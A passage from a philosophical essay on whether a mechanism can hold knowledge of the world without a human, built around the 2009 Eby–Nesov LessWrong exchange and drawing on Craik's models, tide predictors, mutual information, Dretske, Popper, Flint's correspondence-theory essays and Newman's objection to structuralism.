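# Can knowledge of the world exist in a mechanism without a human in the loop?

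## The claim and the exchange it comes from

On one view, a mechanism can hold knowledge of the world without a person anywhere in the system. A tide table or a trained neural network would then have knowledge in much the same sense as a sailor or a physicist does, even with nobody present. Whether this view is right is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge, and for the philosophy of mind. A related question is whether a mechanism that can know how things are can also prefer that they be one way rather than another.

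In 2009 P.J. Eby wrote on LessWrong, a website for essays and arguments about human reasoning, that knowledge of the world can exist in a mechanism without a human in the loop but that preference cannot. Eby, who writes as pjeby, describes himself as a software developer and "mindhacking instructor". His answer was a few sentences long, in a thread that had started on another subject, and it is easy to misquote.

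### A thread about utility functions

The post that opened the thread, *post your utility function*, was about the assumption, common in economics and among LessWrong's readers, that people have utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The post's author had tried to write one down by giving points to a list of things they wanted, and reported that they had failed. When they imagined having either of two things, they would not swap it for the other. Two months later the author compared the numbers with how things had gone and judged them completely wrong. A later post on the site, *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, calls the thread "deeply shocking" because basically nobody had any idea what their utility function was.

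Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, asked how anyone could help a person who had no utility function. One reply was that helping requires only that the person have preferences, meaning an ordering of possible outcomes that guides choice, and that this ordering must meet perhaps two conditions. The person can compare any two outcomes (completeness), and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C (transitivity). The original author's pairs of refusals pose a problem even for this modest standard, because they look like outcomes the person cannot compare. So nobody in the thread could simply assume that people have preferences that meet both conditions for a theory to explain.

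The argument about knowledge grew out of a technical question about utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each member of a set, and one participant wondered what the set should contain. States of the universe would not be enough, because a parent may value raising a child and not just the child's existence, so whole histories of the universe seemed better. Someone objected that the set has to come from a model of the world (the map), not from the world itself (the territory).

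The territory is the world as it is, whatever anyone believes about it. A map is any physical thing, in a head or outside one, whose state stands in for some part of the territory. The terms come from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer, and *The map is the territory* (Siegert, 2011) traces the slogan "The map is not the territory" to a paper of 1931. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* recounts that Korzybski added in 1933 that a correct map has "a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness". For example, a correct map puts Dresden between Paris and Warsaw, where it lies on the ground. This is a structural correspondence, a pairing of parts of a map with parts of the territory in which relations among the map's parts mirror relations among the territory's. S. I. Hayakawa's popular version of 1939 kept the warning but left out the similarity, even though the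 similarity offers a brief theory of how a sheet of paper could hold knowledge.

In the thread, a participant called conchis disputed the idea that people's values concern only their mental map of the world. Someone may care that their friends actually like and respect them, not just that they seem to. Another commenter imagined having to choose between a sister living well on Mars, cut off from all contact, and the sister dying and a chatbot impersonating her in happy weekly chats. The chooser would forget having chosen. The commenter would pick the living sister without hesitation. Eby replied that the chooser is avoiding the pain of imagining her death while choosing, so even this preference concerns an experience rather than events on Mars.

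### What Eby wrote, and what Nesov wrote

In response, someone asked whether human knowledge is also only "of the map" if human preferences are, and if not, how the two differ. Eby answered that any knowledge of the actual territory "can in principle be reduced to mechanical form", and that this does not require the "presence of a human being in the system". A preference, by contrast, "is not a procedure, process, or product". He wrote that mechanical systems have no preferences and "just have behavior".

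Vladimir Nesov, Eby's main opponent, then summarised Eby's position and asked whether the summary was accurate. In Nesov's summary, knowledge exists in the structure of the map and is about the territory, while preference is "a magical property of subjective experience" that no man-made system can implement. Eby said the summary was wrong. He called preference "an illusory magical property projected by brains onto reality", a label that a brain attaches to the tendencies it observes in people, animals and anything else that seems to act.

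Nesov summarized Eby as saying that preference is real, that it exists in experience, and that machines lack it. Eby corrected him, saying that nothing has preference in the sense people suppose, and put human beings on a level with a burglar alarm. Quoting the "magical property" sentence as Eby's therefore attributes to him a belief in the kind of thing he was arguing against.

Nesov had some reason to read Eby this way, though. Eby had written earlier that people have no preferences "that are not about experience or our emotional labeling thereof", which sounds like a view on which preferences exist and concern experience. Later, when Nesov defined preference as an ordering over lotteries on possible worlds, Eby called this a useful reduction but unrelated to the common, "felt" meaning of the word. So feeling has a place in Eby's position, as part of what people ordinarily mean by "preference".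 It is not obvious how something felt can also be a label applied from outside. Eby's answer was that people also apply the label to themselves.

The half about knowledge is also less secure than it looks. Nesov pointed out that someone can write Newton's law of gravitation on a sheet of paper on Earth, whose orbit the law describes. Eby agreed that the shapes correspond but denied that the paper has aboutness, the relation by which a map concerns one particular thing (philosophers call it intentionality). On his account, aboutness requires an observer to connect the map to the thing. The original claim was that knowledge of the territory needs no human. That claim and Eby's account can both be true only if the paper can hold knowledge of the orbit without being about the orbit, or if the observer can itself be a mechanism.

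The two men ended by accusing each other of using private definitions. Eby thought they had been using "about" and "preference" to mean different things, while Nesov thought his technical sense was all that remained once the confusion was gone. Eby wanted people to suffer less from mistaking their maps for the world. He devoted nearly all his effort to preference, and stated the claim about knowledge in a single sentence without arguing for it.

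### Knowledge, information and belief

Hardly anyone would disagree if Eby had said only that mechanisms can hold *information* about the territory. A tree's rings vary with the rainfall of past years, so an examiner could learn about that rainfall from them, and this was true before there were examiners. A belief, by contrast, is a state that a system uses as its picture of how things are, and it may be false. Whether a machine has anything that counts as a belief is part of the dispute.

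Most philosophers hold that a belief must be true to count as knowledge, and that being true by luck is not enough. Bertrand Russell gave the example of a man who looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is running, at a moment when it happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, but few people would say he knows the time.

The same thing can happen with no person involved. Suppose a thermostat's sensor sticks at 20 degrees while the room is at 20 degrees. The reading is correct, but it would also have been 20 in a freezing room. Anyone who thinks a working thermostat knows the temperature should say that this one does not, and be able to explain why.

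### Reducing a thing and denying it

A reduction explains a thing wholly in terms of simpler things, without denying that it exists. The participants in 2009 used the rainbow as their stock example. Optics explains rainbows in terms of sunlight and water droplets, and rainbows still exist. Nobody has discovered what gnomes consist of, because gnomes never existed. The right response is to stop believing in them, which philosophers call elimination.

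*Secrets of the eliminati*, an essay on the same quarrel, describes two views of goals and preferences. Reductionists look for the neurons that make up a preference. Eliminativists hold that humans have goals and preferences only at a high level of abstraction. The essay leans toward the eliminativist view, which is close to Eby's, because people have different tendencies in different situations, and "preference" appears when somebody tries to sort those tendencies into categories.

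In these terms, Eby reduced knowledge but eliminated preference, so he needs a reason for treating them differently. He argued that believing in preferences out in the territory means believing in basic mental entities, which he called supernaturalism. This reason seems insufficient, because somebody who reduces preference to simpler parts denies that it is basic, just as Eby does with knowledge, and "knowledge" is also a mental word. Nesov proposed treating the two alike, each as a relation between a mind and possible states of the territory. To reject that proposal, Eby's side has to find some feature that preference has and knowledge lacks.

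Feeling is the obvious candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations", of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". "Subjective" might mean only that the evaluation belongs to an agent, or it might mean that making the evaluation feels like something. A mechanism could plausibly have evaluations of its own without feeling anything when it makes them.

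### Four places for a human

The phrase "without a human being in the system" is less precise than it sounds, because an account of knowledge can involve a person in four ways.

Every chart has a cartographer. That may be why the chart holds knowledge, or it may only be how the chart came to exist. Eby asked whether an alarm system that formed by chance from a jumble of parts would have preferences. Similarly, one can ask whether a chart that formed by chance would contain knowledge of a coast.

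Somebody may have to *read* the chart, because the same wavy line could represent a shoreline or a patient's temperature, and the marks alone don't determine which. Or knowledge may require a *conscious knower*, someone for whom there is something it is like to grasp what the chart shows. In that case, a device could steer every ship safely into harbour and still know nothing.

The role people most easily overlook is the *source of purposes*. An underground railway map badly distorts distances but gets the order of stations right, so it is good for passengers and bad for tunnellers. Which standard applies seems to depend on somebody's aims.

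A human is in the loop if an account of knowledge still needs that person in any of these ways. One role can be filled while the others are empty. A weather station on an uninhabited island has makers, whose purposes determined what it measures, but while its radio is down it has no reader, and nobody on the island is conscious of the pressure. Read literally, Eby's sentence rules out only people who are present in the system, such as a resident reader or knower. It doesn't rule out the station's makers or their purposes. The stronger claim that nothing about the station's knowledge depends on people would need a separate defence, which Eby might not have wanted to give, since he located the "wanting" of a thermostat in its maker.

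### What a reduction has to explain

Saying that knowledge is "really just" a correspondence between a mechanism and the world is cheap. A reduction that earns the name has to account for what people already recognise about knowledge, and at least six things need explaining:

- **Which correspondences count.** With enough freedom in choosing which grain stands for which street, the sand on a beach corresponds to the plan of Paris. The stuck thermostat corresponds to its room. Neither should qualify.
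- **What a map is about.** Eby asked whether a roundish rock that resembles the moon is about the moon, and whether a second rock of the same shape is about the moon or about the first rock. Resemblance alone gives no answer.
- **How a map can be wrong.** If a map concerns whatever it corresponds to, then a chart that fails to match the coast is not a mistaken chart of that coast. It is a chart of nothing, or of some other coast that it happens to fit.
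- **Why some information is accessible and some is not.** The product of two large prime numbers fixes both primes exactly, yet a person or computer holding the product may have no practical way to find them. It would be odd to say that they know the primes.
- **How knowledge grows.** Some growth comes from new observations. But Nesov noted that by examining a model people can discover properties of the real thing that were not apparent when they built the model. Nothing new has arrived from the territory in such a case, and still somebody seems to have learned something.
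- **How a map can describe a world that contains it.** Eby held that no map can express its own relation to the territory, because the territory would then have to be inside the map. Nesov's retort was "Your head describes how your head rotates around the Sun." The philosopher Josiah Royce had met a relative of this problem in 1899, as *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* relates: a perfectly exact map, drawn somewhere on the ground it depicts, must contain a map of itself, which must contain another, without end. Royce was illustrating a kind of infinite sequence and granted that nobody could physically make such a thing. The regress depends on the map being exact, point for point. A coarser map can mark its own position with a dot and stop there.

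## The view that knowledge is a correspondence an artefact can carry

Eby gave no argument for his sentence about knowledge, but the psychologist Kenneth Craik had already published a good one in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). Craik asked how an engineer can find out that a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge and sending a train over it. The engineer has no bridge in their head, yet reaches roughly the result that the expensive experiment would have given.

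Craik divided prediction into three steps. An engineer translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the new ones back, either by building to the design or by recognising that a prediction has come true. Craik pointed out that machines do this too. In a calculating machine, an anti-aircraft predictor or Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, the positions of gears represent an outside process. The mechanism moves the gears to new positions, which represent what the process will do later.

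Craik called any physical system a model if it has a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. A model works in the same way as its original in the aspects under consideration, but it need not look like it. The pulleys and levers of Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, look nothing like the sea. Craik hypothesised that brains work on this principle. An animal that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in the model and avoid the dangerous ones. Shipbuilders similarly tested the design of the *Queen Mary* on a model in a tank, because mistakes in a full-size liner are expensive.

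If Craik is right, a sailor's knowledge of the tides is the same kind of thing as the tide predictor's, though it differs in flexibility and range. He offered this as a hypothesis to follow until people found where it broke down, and he thought the anatomical evidence was still scanty.

### Relations that carry over

"Similar relation-structure" needs a definition, because almost any two things are similar in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) gives the usual one, which comes from mathematical logic. A structure is a set of objects and some relations among them. The objects can be desks or planets, since only their number and which of them stand in which relations matter.

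Let *f* be a function that assigns a part of the territory to each part of the map, and pair each relation *R* among the map's parts with a relation *R\** in the territory. Then *f* preserves *R* if, for any parts *a* and *b* of the map,

*R*(*a*, *b*) holds if and only if *R\**(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds.

Three dots in a row on a sheet of paper can be paired with Paris, Dresden and Warsaw in six ways. Only one pairing preserves the relation, so that one dot is to the left of another (*R*) exactly when its city is to the west of the other's (*R\**). A function that preserves all the relations and pairs the objects one to one, with none left over, is an isomorphism. Real maps are rarely that exact. A homomorphism is a weaker mapping that can send many objects to one, as when every house in Dresden is mapped to the same dot.

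This definition puts few limits on which relations can be paired (somebody could pair "left of" with "east of"), and critics argue that this makes correspondences too easy to find. But a sensible pairing explains how anyone can learn about one thing by looking at another, which would otherwise be puzzling. The philosopher Chris Swoyer named this way of learning "surrogative reasoning" in 1991. A person finds that some relation holds on the map and uses the function to turn that finding into a claim about the territory, as when someone measures a route on a chart with a piece of string.

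If someone at dinner announces that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar, the announcement gives nobody a way to learn about Madagascar from the shaker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A chart of Madagascar would be informative even to a person who found it in a drawer and had to work out what it was. This contrast seems to me the best intuitive support for the view, because both cases involve a human decision, but people can learn about Madagascar only from the chart. Artiga (2026) lists Swoyer, Ramsey, Churchland, Shea and several others as defenders of structuralism, which holds that mechanisms that exploit structural correspondences are the clearest cases of representation.

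### Two wheels and a fortnight

Kelvin's machine is a clear example of surrogative reasoning because its arithmetic takes few steps. Each wheel turns at the pace of one regular influence on the sea and moves a pulley up and down. A single wire running over all the pulleys adds their movements together, and its end moves a pen.

Consider a machine with only two wheels. One turns once in 12.42 hours, which is half the time between one passage of the moon overhead and the next. The other turns once in 12.00 hours, half a solar day. Suppose that at some harbour the moon's wheel should move the water 2 metres either side of its average level and the sun's wheel 1 metre. (These are round numbers for illustration.) The height of the water after *t* hours is then

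*h*(*t*) = 2 cos(2π*t* / 12.42) + 1 cos(2π*t* / 12.00).

At the start both wheels are at the top and the water is 3 metres above average. The sun's wheel is slightly faster and gains 1/12.00 − 1/12.42, or about 0.00282 of a turn, every hour. After about 177 hours it is half a turn ahead, so one wheel is at the bottom when the other is at the top, and high water reaches only about 1 metre. After about 355 hours it is a full turn ahead, having made 29.57 turns to the moon's 28.57. The two wheels are then in step again, and high water is back to nearly 3 metres.

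The machine draws tides that swell and shrink over 355 hours, or 14.8 days. Sailors call the large tides springs and the small ones neaps. No wheel has a period of 14.8 days, and nobody put that number in. The machine also has no part for the phases of the moon, yet its cycle is very close to half the 29.5 days between one new moon and the next. Real spring tides come soon after new and full moon. Someone who had never looked at the night sky could discover the fortnightly rhythm from the pen's curve and check it at the beach.

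Kelvin's machine illustrates Nesov's point that a model can reveal more than its builders knew, although people had noticed spring tides long before Kelvin. Eby agreed, with the reservation that the model only suggests or predicts the new properties. That reservation is fair, and it applies equally to a sailor who works out next month's tides in his head.

The same machine can be wrong. If its builder rounds the moon's period to 12.4 hours, the cycle lengthens to 372 hours, or 15.5 days. After ten cycles the machine is a week late and draws neap tides when the sea has spring tides. But the badly set machine corresponds perfectly to an imaginary sea whose moon orbits slightly more slowly, so a defender of pure structure has to explain why it is a mistaken model of the real sea rather than a faithful model of the imaginary one.

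Bartels, in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (2006), replies by separating content from target. A homomorphism determines what a thing could represent, and a further mechanism, intentional or causal, determines what it actually represents. The tide machine shows how a causal mechanism might do this. Technicians calculated the size and starting position of each wheel for each port from long records of the water level there. A machine with Liverpool's settings is about Liverpool because Liverpool's water helped to produce those settings. It misrepresents Liverpool when the curve its pen draws doesn't match the water level there. In principle, a machine could do the technicians' work itself by adjusting its wheels using readings from a gauge.

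No machine of this kind matches its port in every respect. Craik expected such differences, since a model identical to its original would be another original. Joho the Blog's *Predicting the tides based on purposefully false models* describes an American predictor of 1914 with 15,000 pieces. It took account of 37 components of the tide and printed its results, so nobody had to copy them from dials, but it left out the effects of weather on the water.

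### Measuring dependence in bits

A chart that a surveyor drew from a coast can have the same outline as one that formed by chance, and we cannot tell them apart by their structure. Craik saw a version of this problem. He observed that nature is full of parallel processes, such as the emptying of a pool and the discharge of a cat's electrified fur, but mostly lacks the "receptors" and means of communication that would let one process respond to another.

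Mutual information measures whether one thing does depend on another. It is the number of bits by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If the possible states of *X* have probabilities *p*, the uncertainty about *X* (its entropy) is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

and the mutual information between *X* and *Y* is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where the last term is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Y* is known.

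Suppose the water is above a mark on the harbour wall half the time, and a sensor reports "high" or "low" but is wrong one time in ten. Before anyone consults the sensor, there is 1 bit of uncertainty, as with a fair coin. A reading has a 0.9 chance of being right, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. The sensor therefore supplies about 0.53 bits per reading. With an error rate of 1 in 100 it would supply 0.92 bits, and with an error rate of one half it would supply none.

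The chart that formed by chance has no mutual information with the coast, because its outline would have been equally likely whatever the coast's shape. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has none with its room, because it would read 20 at any temperature. Both matched what they were taken to represent, so requiring statistical dependence rules out cases that requiring only a matching structure would allow.

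But a signal can carry mutual information and still be wrong. A sensor that is always wrong supplies a full bit, as much as a perfect one, because anyone who knows this can reverse the reading. Mutual information also leaves out the most impressive thing about the tide machine, which is what it produces when someone turns the crank. Everything the pen draws follows from how the wheels are set, and it is a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with the source. By this measure, a year of turning the crank adds nothing about the sea to what the settings already held. Yet people built these machines to get the curve the pen draws. So I think a good account of knowledge will need both dependence, which gets facts about the sea into the machine, and structure, which lets something come out that was not apparent before.

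### Dretske's information and Armstrong's thermometer

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, tried to build a theory of knowledge on this mathematics. In Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, his own summary of a 1981 book, he began with a complaint about it. Mutual information is an average over everything a channel might carry. One message might be that a grandmother has had a stroke, and another that a daughter is getting married. An engineer can average the amounts of information in the two messages, but there is no average of what they say. Dretske wanted a theory of the *content* of a single signal, and he defined it like this:

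A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone.

Here *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol given its reading is 1.

Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 is severe. The harbour sensor supplies half a bit per reading, but by his definition it never carries the information that the water is high, because a reading of "high" leaves a 10 per cent chance that it is low. He was this strict partly because a lower threshold, such as 0.9, would cause problems. A signal could carry the information that it is raining (at 0.91) and the information that it is windy (at 0.91) without carrying the information that it is raining and windy, because the probability of both might be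 under 0.9. Information could also be lost in copying. If each link in a chain of messages is reliable to 0.91, two links together may be reliable to only about 0.83, so the chain would fail to carry the information even though each link carried it. His other reason was that a high probability is not enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, the composition of the bag is not enough for anyone to know that the ball is red.

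The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. I find it hard to see how any physical instrument could satisfy it without some restriction on which possibilities count. Dretske was aware of this worry and appealed to "relevant alternatives". He held that a gauge can deliver information even if it would fail in some far-fetched circumstance, provided that circumstance is not a live possibility. We then have to say what makes a possibility live, and the answer might again depend on people's interests.

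In return, Dretske gets a partial theory of aboutness with no observer in it. If two rooms are both at 72°F and one has a thermometer in it, the reading matches both rooms but carries information only about the thermometer's own room. The thermometer would not have read 72 unless that room had been at 72, whereas the other room made no difference. By the same test, Eby's roundish rock carries no information about the moon or the second rock, however closely it resembles them, unless one of them had something to do with its shape.

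Dretske insisted that information of this kind existed before people did and does not depend on anyone interpreting it. He called it "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". The *k* in his definition seems to be an exception, because it stands for what the receiver already knows. For example, a chess player who learns that an opponent's knight is not on one square can work out where it is only if they have already ruled out all but one of the other squares. Dretske answered that one can explain this earlier knowledge by applying the definition again, and so on back until there is no earlier knowledge to explain.

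In Jaeger's (2004) formulation, a subject knows that *s* is *F* if and only if the subject believes it and the information that *s* is *F* causes or sustains that belief. On this account, a man who happens to read the correct time from Russell's stopped clock does not know the time, because the clock carries no information about the time that could have caused his true belief.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong had reached a similar view by comparing beliefs to thermometer readings. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he considered beliefs that people do not infer from anything else, such as the belief that there is a noise outside. He held that such a belief is knowledge when it is related to the fact as a good thermometer's reading is related to the temperature. Given the state of the instrument and the laws of nature, the temperature has to be what the instrument shows. A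 faulty thermometer may still sometimes show the right temperature, and Armstrong compared it to a person whose belief is true by luck. The comparison suits his purpose well because a liquid thermometer has some structure too. As Maley points out in *Structural and Analog Representation*, the column gets taller as the temperature rises, so the order of the heights mirrors the order of the temperatures.

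Someone can have thermometer-like knowledge without being able to explain why the belief is reliable, and many philosophers think knowledge requires more than this. Neither Armstrong nor Dretske supports the claim that thermometers know things. Armstrong compared knowers to thermometers in one respect, and thermometers have no beliefs. Dretske asked why persons are sources of meaning when television sets, which also process information, are not. Their accounts support Eby on a narrower point, that nothing in the *connection* between a knower and a fact has to be human. The remaining question is what it takes to be a believer. Dretske described a belief as an internal structure that has acquired, through learning, the job of carrying certain information. He presumed that such structures would be neural, but I see nothing in his description that only neurons could satisfy.

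### Knowledge on the shelf

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Karl Popper (1968) distinguished knowledge in the sense of "I know", which is a state of somebody's mind, from scientific knowledge, which consists of theories, problems and arguments. He called the second kind "knowledge without a knower" and argued that it does not depend on anyone believing it or claiming to have it.

Popper's main argument was a pair of thought experiments. In the first, people lose all their machines and tools and everything they have learned about making and using them, but libraries and the ability to learn from them survive. Popper thought that civilisation could get going again after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed as well, and recovery takes many millennia. People have lost the same learning in both cases, so the difference must be due to what the books contain.

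This is a strong argument that libraries hold something beyond the states of living minds. It is a weaker argument that a library would hold knowledge with nobody to read it, because both experiments keep people who are able to learn. Popper addressed that question separately. He rejected the feeling that an unread book is "just paper with black spots on it", and compared it to a wasps' nest, which is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have gone. He also argued that a book does not need a human author. A computer might calculate and print logarithm tables to fifty decimal places, and libraries might store them without anyone ever looking at most of the figures. Popper held that each figure would still contain objective knowledge.

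Popper conceded that black spots become a book because somebody *could* understand them, even if nobody ever does. He imagined visitors from space deciphering the logarithm tables after the human race has died out. His account therefore needs a possible reader, though not an actual one, and it is debatable whether a possible reader counts as a human in the loop. He also used "knowledge" more loosely than most people do, since he said that books contain objective knowledge whether their contents are true or false. If Eby had meant only knowledge in this sense, his claim would be safe, but it would not distinguish an accurate tide table from an inaccurate one.

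Logarithms are also a problem for Dretske. A correct logarithm could not have been otherwise, so its probability is 1 before any signal arrives. Dretske's definition requires the signal to raise the probability from something less than 1, so no book, computer or teacher can carry the information that a logarithm has a particular value. His theory therefore excludes Popper's favourite example of knowledge in an artefact, unless it is repaired. The reason is the same as with the crank of the tide machine: neither probability nor mutual information measures what is gained by working something out.

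In *Thing Knowledge* (2004), the philosopher Davis Baird extended Popper's idea from books to instruments. In 1821 Michael Faraday built a device in which a wire carrying an electric current circled a magnet, and he sent small working copies to other scientists. Physicists disagreed about the theory of the effect, but anyone with a copy could produce it. Baird concluded that the device itself carried knowledge, of a kind that no description of the device could fully capture. He made a similar claim about measuring instruments, whose makers build what they know into the apparatus so that the user does not have to know it.

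I am less sure of this than of Popper's case. Faraday's correspondents learned from the device, but people also learn from volcanoes, and nobody concludes that volcanoes bear knowledge. Baird can answer that Faraday arranged the parts so that the effect would appear reliably and on demand. That seems to describe the difference correctly, but the explanation then relies heavily on a maker and his purposes.

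### What an accurate belief costs

All of these writers assume that facts have to get into a map somehow. In an essay dated 27 February 2008, Yudkowsky tried to show that physics requires this. *[SEQ RERUN] The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* gives the essay's conclusion as "To form accurate beliefs about something, you really do have to observe it."

The argument starts from the premise that knowledge has to be physically somewhere. If a system *M* has an accurate picture of a system *Y*, the state of *M* must be correlated with the state of *Y*. Suppose that each can be in any of four equally likely states, so that each has an entropy of 2 bits. If the two are independent, the pair can be in any of sixteen states and has 4 bits. If *M* always matches *Y*, only four of those sixteen combinations are possible, and the pair has 2 bits. In general,

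*H*(*M*, *Y*) = *H*(*M*) + *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*M*; *Y*).

Gaining mutual information therefore means shrinking the range of states that the pair could be in. But Liouville's theorem, from classical physics, implies that the range of possible states of a closed system never shrinks. Sixteen possible states of the pair cannot become four unless the range of states of something else, such as the surrounding air, grows to compensate. So *M* can come to match *Y* only if the two interact and the interaction widens the range of possible states of their surroundings.

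Suppose that acquiring a match with *Y* required no work. *M* could use its knowledge to put *Y* into a single state, whatever state *Y* had been in, by applying one push if *Y* is in state 2, a different push if it is in state 3, and so on. If *Y* is a quantity of warm water, this cools it and yields useful work. *M* could then acquire a fresh match and repeat this forever, turning warm water into ice and electricity with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out.

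Physicists often say the unavoidable increase in entropy occurs when *M* erases its old record to make room for a new one, rather than when it observes. Yudkowsky regarded this as a choice of words that does not change the mathematics. Under this argument, *M* could still guess the state of *Y* and be right one time in four, but it could not reliably match *Y* across all the states *Y* might have been in unless the two interacted.

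No step of this derivation mentions a person or a mind, and the same constraint applies to a tide gauge, a retina and a physicist. That is about as much support as Eby could expect from thermodynamics. But the result shows only that correlation is necessary for knowing about the world, not that it is sufficient, since a stone warmed by the sun is also correlated with the weather.

Yudkowsky also set aside the discovery of logical truths, partly because he was still working out how to treat it formally. He noted that such knowledge does not help anyone extract work from warm water, since a reversible computer can find logical truths using arbitrarily little energy. His argument therefore applies to the settings of a tide machine, which somebody had to get from the moon, the sun and the harbour, but not to calculating the spring tides from those settings or to any figure in Popper's logarithm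 tables.

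## Which correspondences count as knowledge

Correlation is not enough for knowledge, and it isn't obvious that adding a matching structure makes it enough. The main objection to the correspondence view is that almost everything corresponds to almost everything else. If a chart contains knowledge of the coast because it corresponds to the coast, then the paving stones on the quay probably contain some knowledge of the coast too.

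There are two arguments for this conclusion, and they need different answers. The physical argument is that things that interact leave traces on each other, and in a world full of light nearly everything interacts. The logical argument is that anyone free to choose which relations to compare can find a match between any two collections of the same size.

### Looking for knowledge in a shipping container

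In the essay series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) imagined a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. He asked what would make it true, at the level of physics, that knowledge is accumulating in one region of the container. He wanted to find out what a machine knows by inspecting its mechanism, in case the machine's own reports were deceptive. The opening essay, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), therefore ruled out any definition that takes "agent" or "computer" as a basic notion. His search is a good test of Eby's claim because a definition that met his conditions would mention neither a person nor a reader.

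He first defined knowledge in terms of resemblance. A region accumulates knowledge as it comes to look more like its surroundings, as a sheet of paper does while a sailor draws the coast on it. This resemblance can be measured, because the brightness of a point on a street map helps predict the brightness of the same point on the ground. But a computer can store the same chart as a file, and the layout of charges in its memory looks nothing like a coast. The charges are still related to the coast in some way, but nobody could find that relation by examining the memory at a single moment.

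Flint then tried mutual information, which doesn't depend on how the information is encoded. Suppose somebody repeatedly hides an object in the container, each time in one of eight equally likely places, and a computer with a camera searches for it and stores its location. After the search, the computer's memory and the object's location share 3 bits of information, whatever format the programmer chose.

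However, the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case. A photon can excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so the state of the case also depends on where the object was. If these traces are distinct enough, the case has the same 3 bits as the memory. In Flint's more extreme example, photons from the Earth imprint details of human affairs on a rock in orbit.

Mutual information also gives strange results for self-knowledge. Knowing *X* leaves no uncertainty about *X*, so *I*(*X*; *X*) = *H*(*X*), and everything has complete information about itself. By this measure, a rock is "a perfect map of itself", as Flint put it, and a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor gains no knowledge of itself.

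He next proposed, in *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, ignoring most of the physical detail. A digital abstraction layer is a way of grouping a system's fine-grained states so that the present group is enough to predict the next one. In a memory cell, many arrangements of electrons count as "high" and many others as "low". Someone who knew all the highs and lows could predict what the computer would do next without knowing about individual electrons. The four bases of DNA form another such layer, with 2 bits per base. Most ways of grouping states are useless for prediction. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a grid of cells turns on and off by a fixed rule, and knowing whether each row has an odd or even number of cells on is not enough to predict the same for the next step.

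Flint suggested that knowledge is the mutual information between the grouped states of a region and the fine-grained state of the whole system. This definition excludes stray photon traces on the case, because they aren't part of any such grouping. But a camera that stores every frame has at least as much information about its surroundings as a robot that watches the same scene, works out a model and discards the frames. Processing cannot increase mutual information, so replacing recordings with a model never counts as a gain in knowledge. Flint would rank the two in the opposite order, since he would be mildly concerned to learn that his robot vacuum cleaner stored its sensor data, and much more concerned to learn that it was deriving sophisticated models of human psychology.

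Flint had hoped that the definition would at least solve the problem of self-knowledge. A commenter pointed out that the fine-grained state of a thing determines its grouped state, so the mutual information between the two is the entropy of the grouped state. Flint agreed that he had overlooked this. His last attempt defined knowledge by its effect on action.

Two hypothetical objects from space show what these definitions miss. One is a manual of spaceship design that aliens wrote for any intelligent species that might find it. It uses pictures to introduce a code, uses the code to explain a section in finer print, and eventually reaches the theory. The other is a recorder that has drifted through the cosmos and stored enough data for a sufficiently intelligent mind to derive the same theory. Neither object predicts anything by itself. The recorder probably corresponds to the universe in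 much finer detail, since it also holds facts about particular stars and planets. Yet the manual seems to contain knowledge of spaceship design, while the recorder seems to contain only the evidence for it.

Flint resisted the idea that the manual contains knowledge *for us* because we could read it, since people might well decode the recorder too if they had long enough. He also worried that making knowledge relative to a recipient would remove the objective difference between a careful history of a battle and a careless one. This worry seems exaggerated, because whether a particular recipient could learn the truth about the battle from a particular book is itself an objective matter.

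### Newman's theorem on a windowsill

The logical argument is older. Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, as a blind man could know a picture from a description. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing.

Three objects are enough to prove his point. Put a cup, a key and a pebble on a windowsill, and suppose the wanted structure is that of Paris, Dresden and Warsaw under the relation "west of". Paris is west of both the others, Dresden is west of Warsaw, and no other ordered pair qualifies. Pair the cup with Paris, the key with Dresden and the pebble with Warsaw. Then define a relation *S* by listing the pairs for which it holds:

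*S* = {(cup, key), (cup, pebble), (key, pebble)}.

The relation *S* holds between two objects on the windowsill exactly when the city paired with the first is west of the city paired with the second. The objects under *S* therefore have the same structure as the cities under "west of", so the pairing is an isomorphism. The only fact about the objects used in the proof is that there are three of them.

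The same method works for a set *A* of any size. Given any relation *R* on a set *B* with equally many members, and any one-to-one pairing *f* of *A* with *B*, we can define a relation *S* on *A* such that *S*(*x*, *y*) holds exactly when *R*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) does. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible two-place relations on them, and these already include every pattern such a relation can make on three objects.

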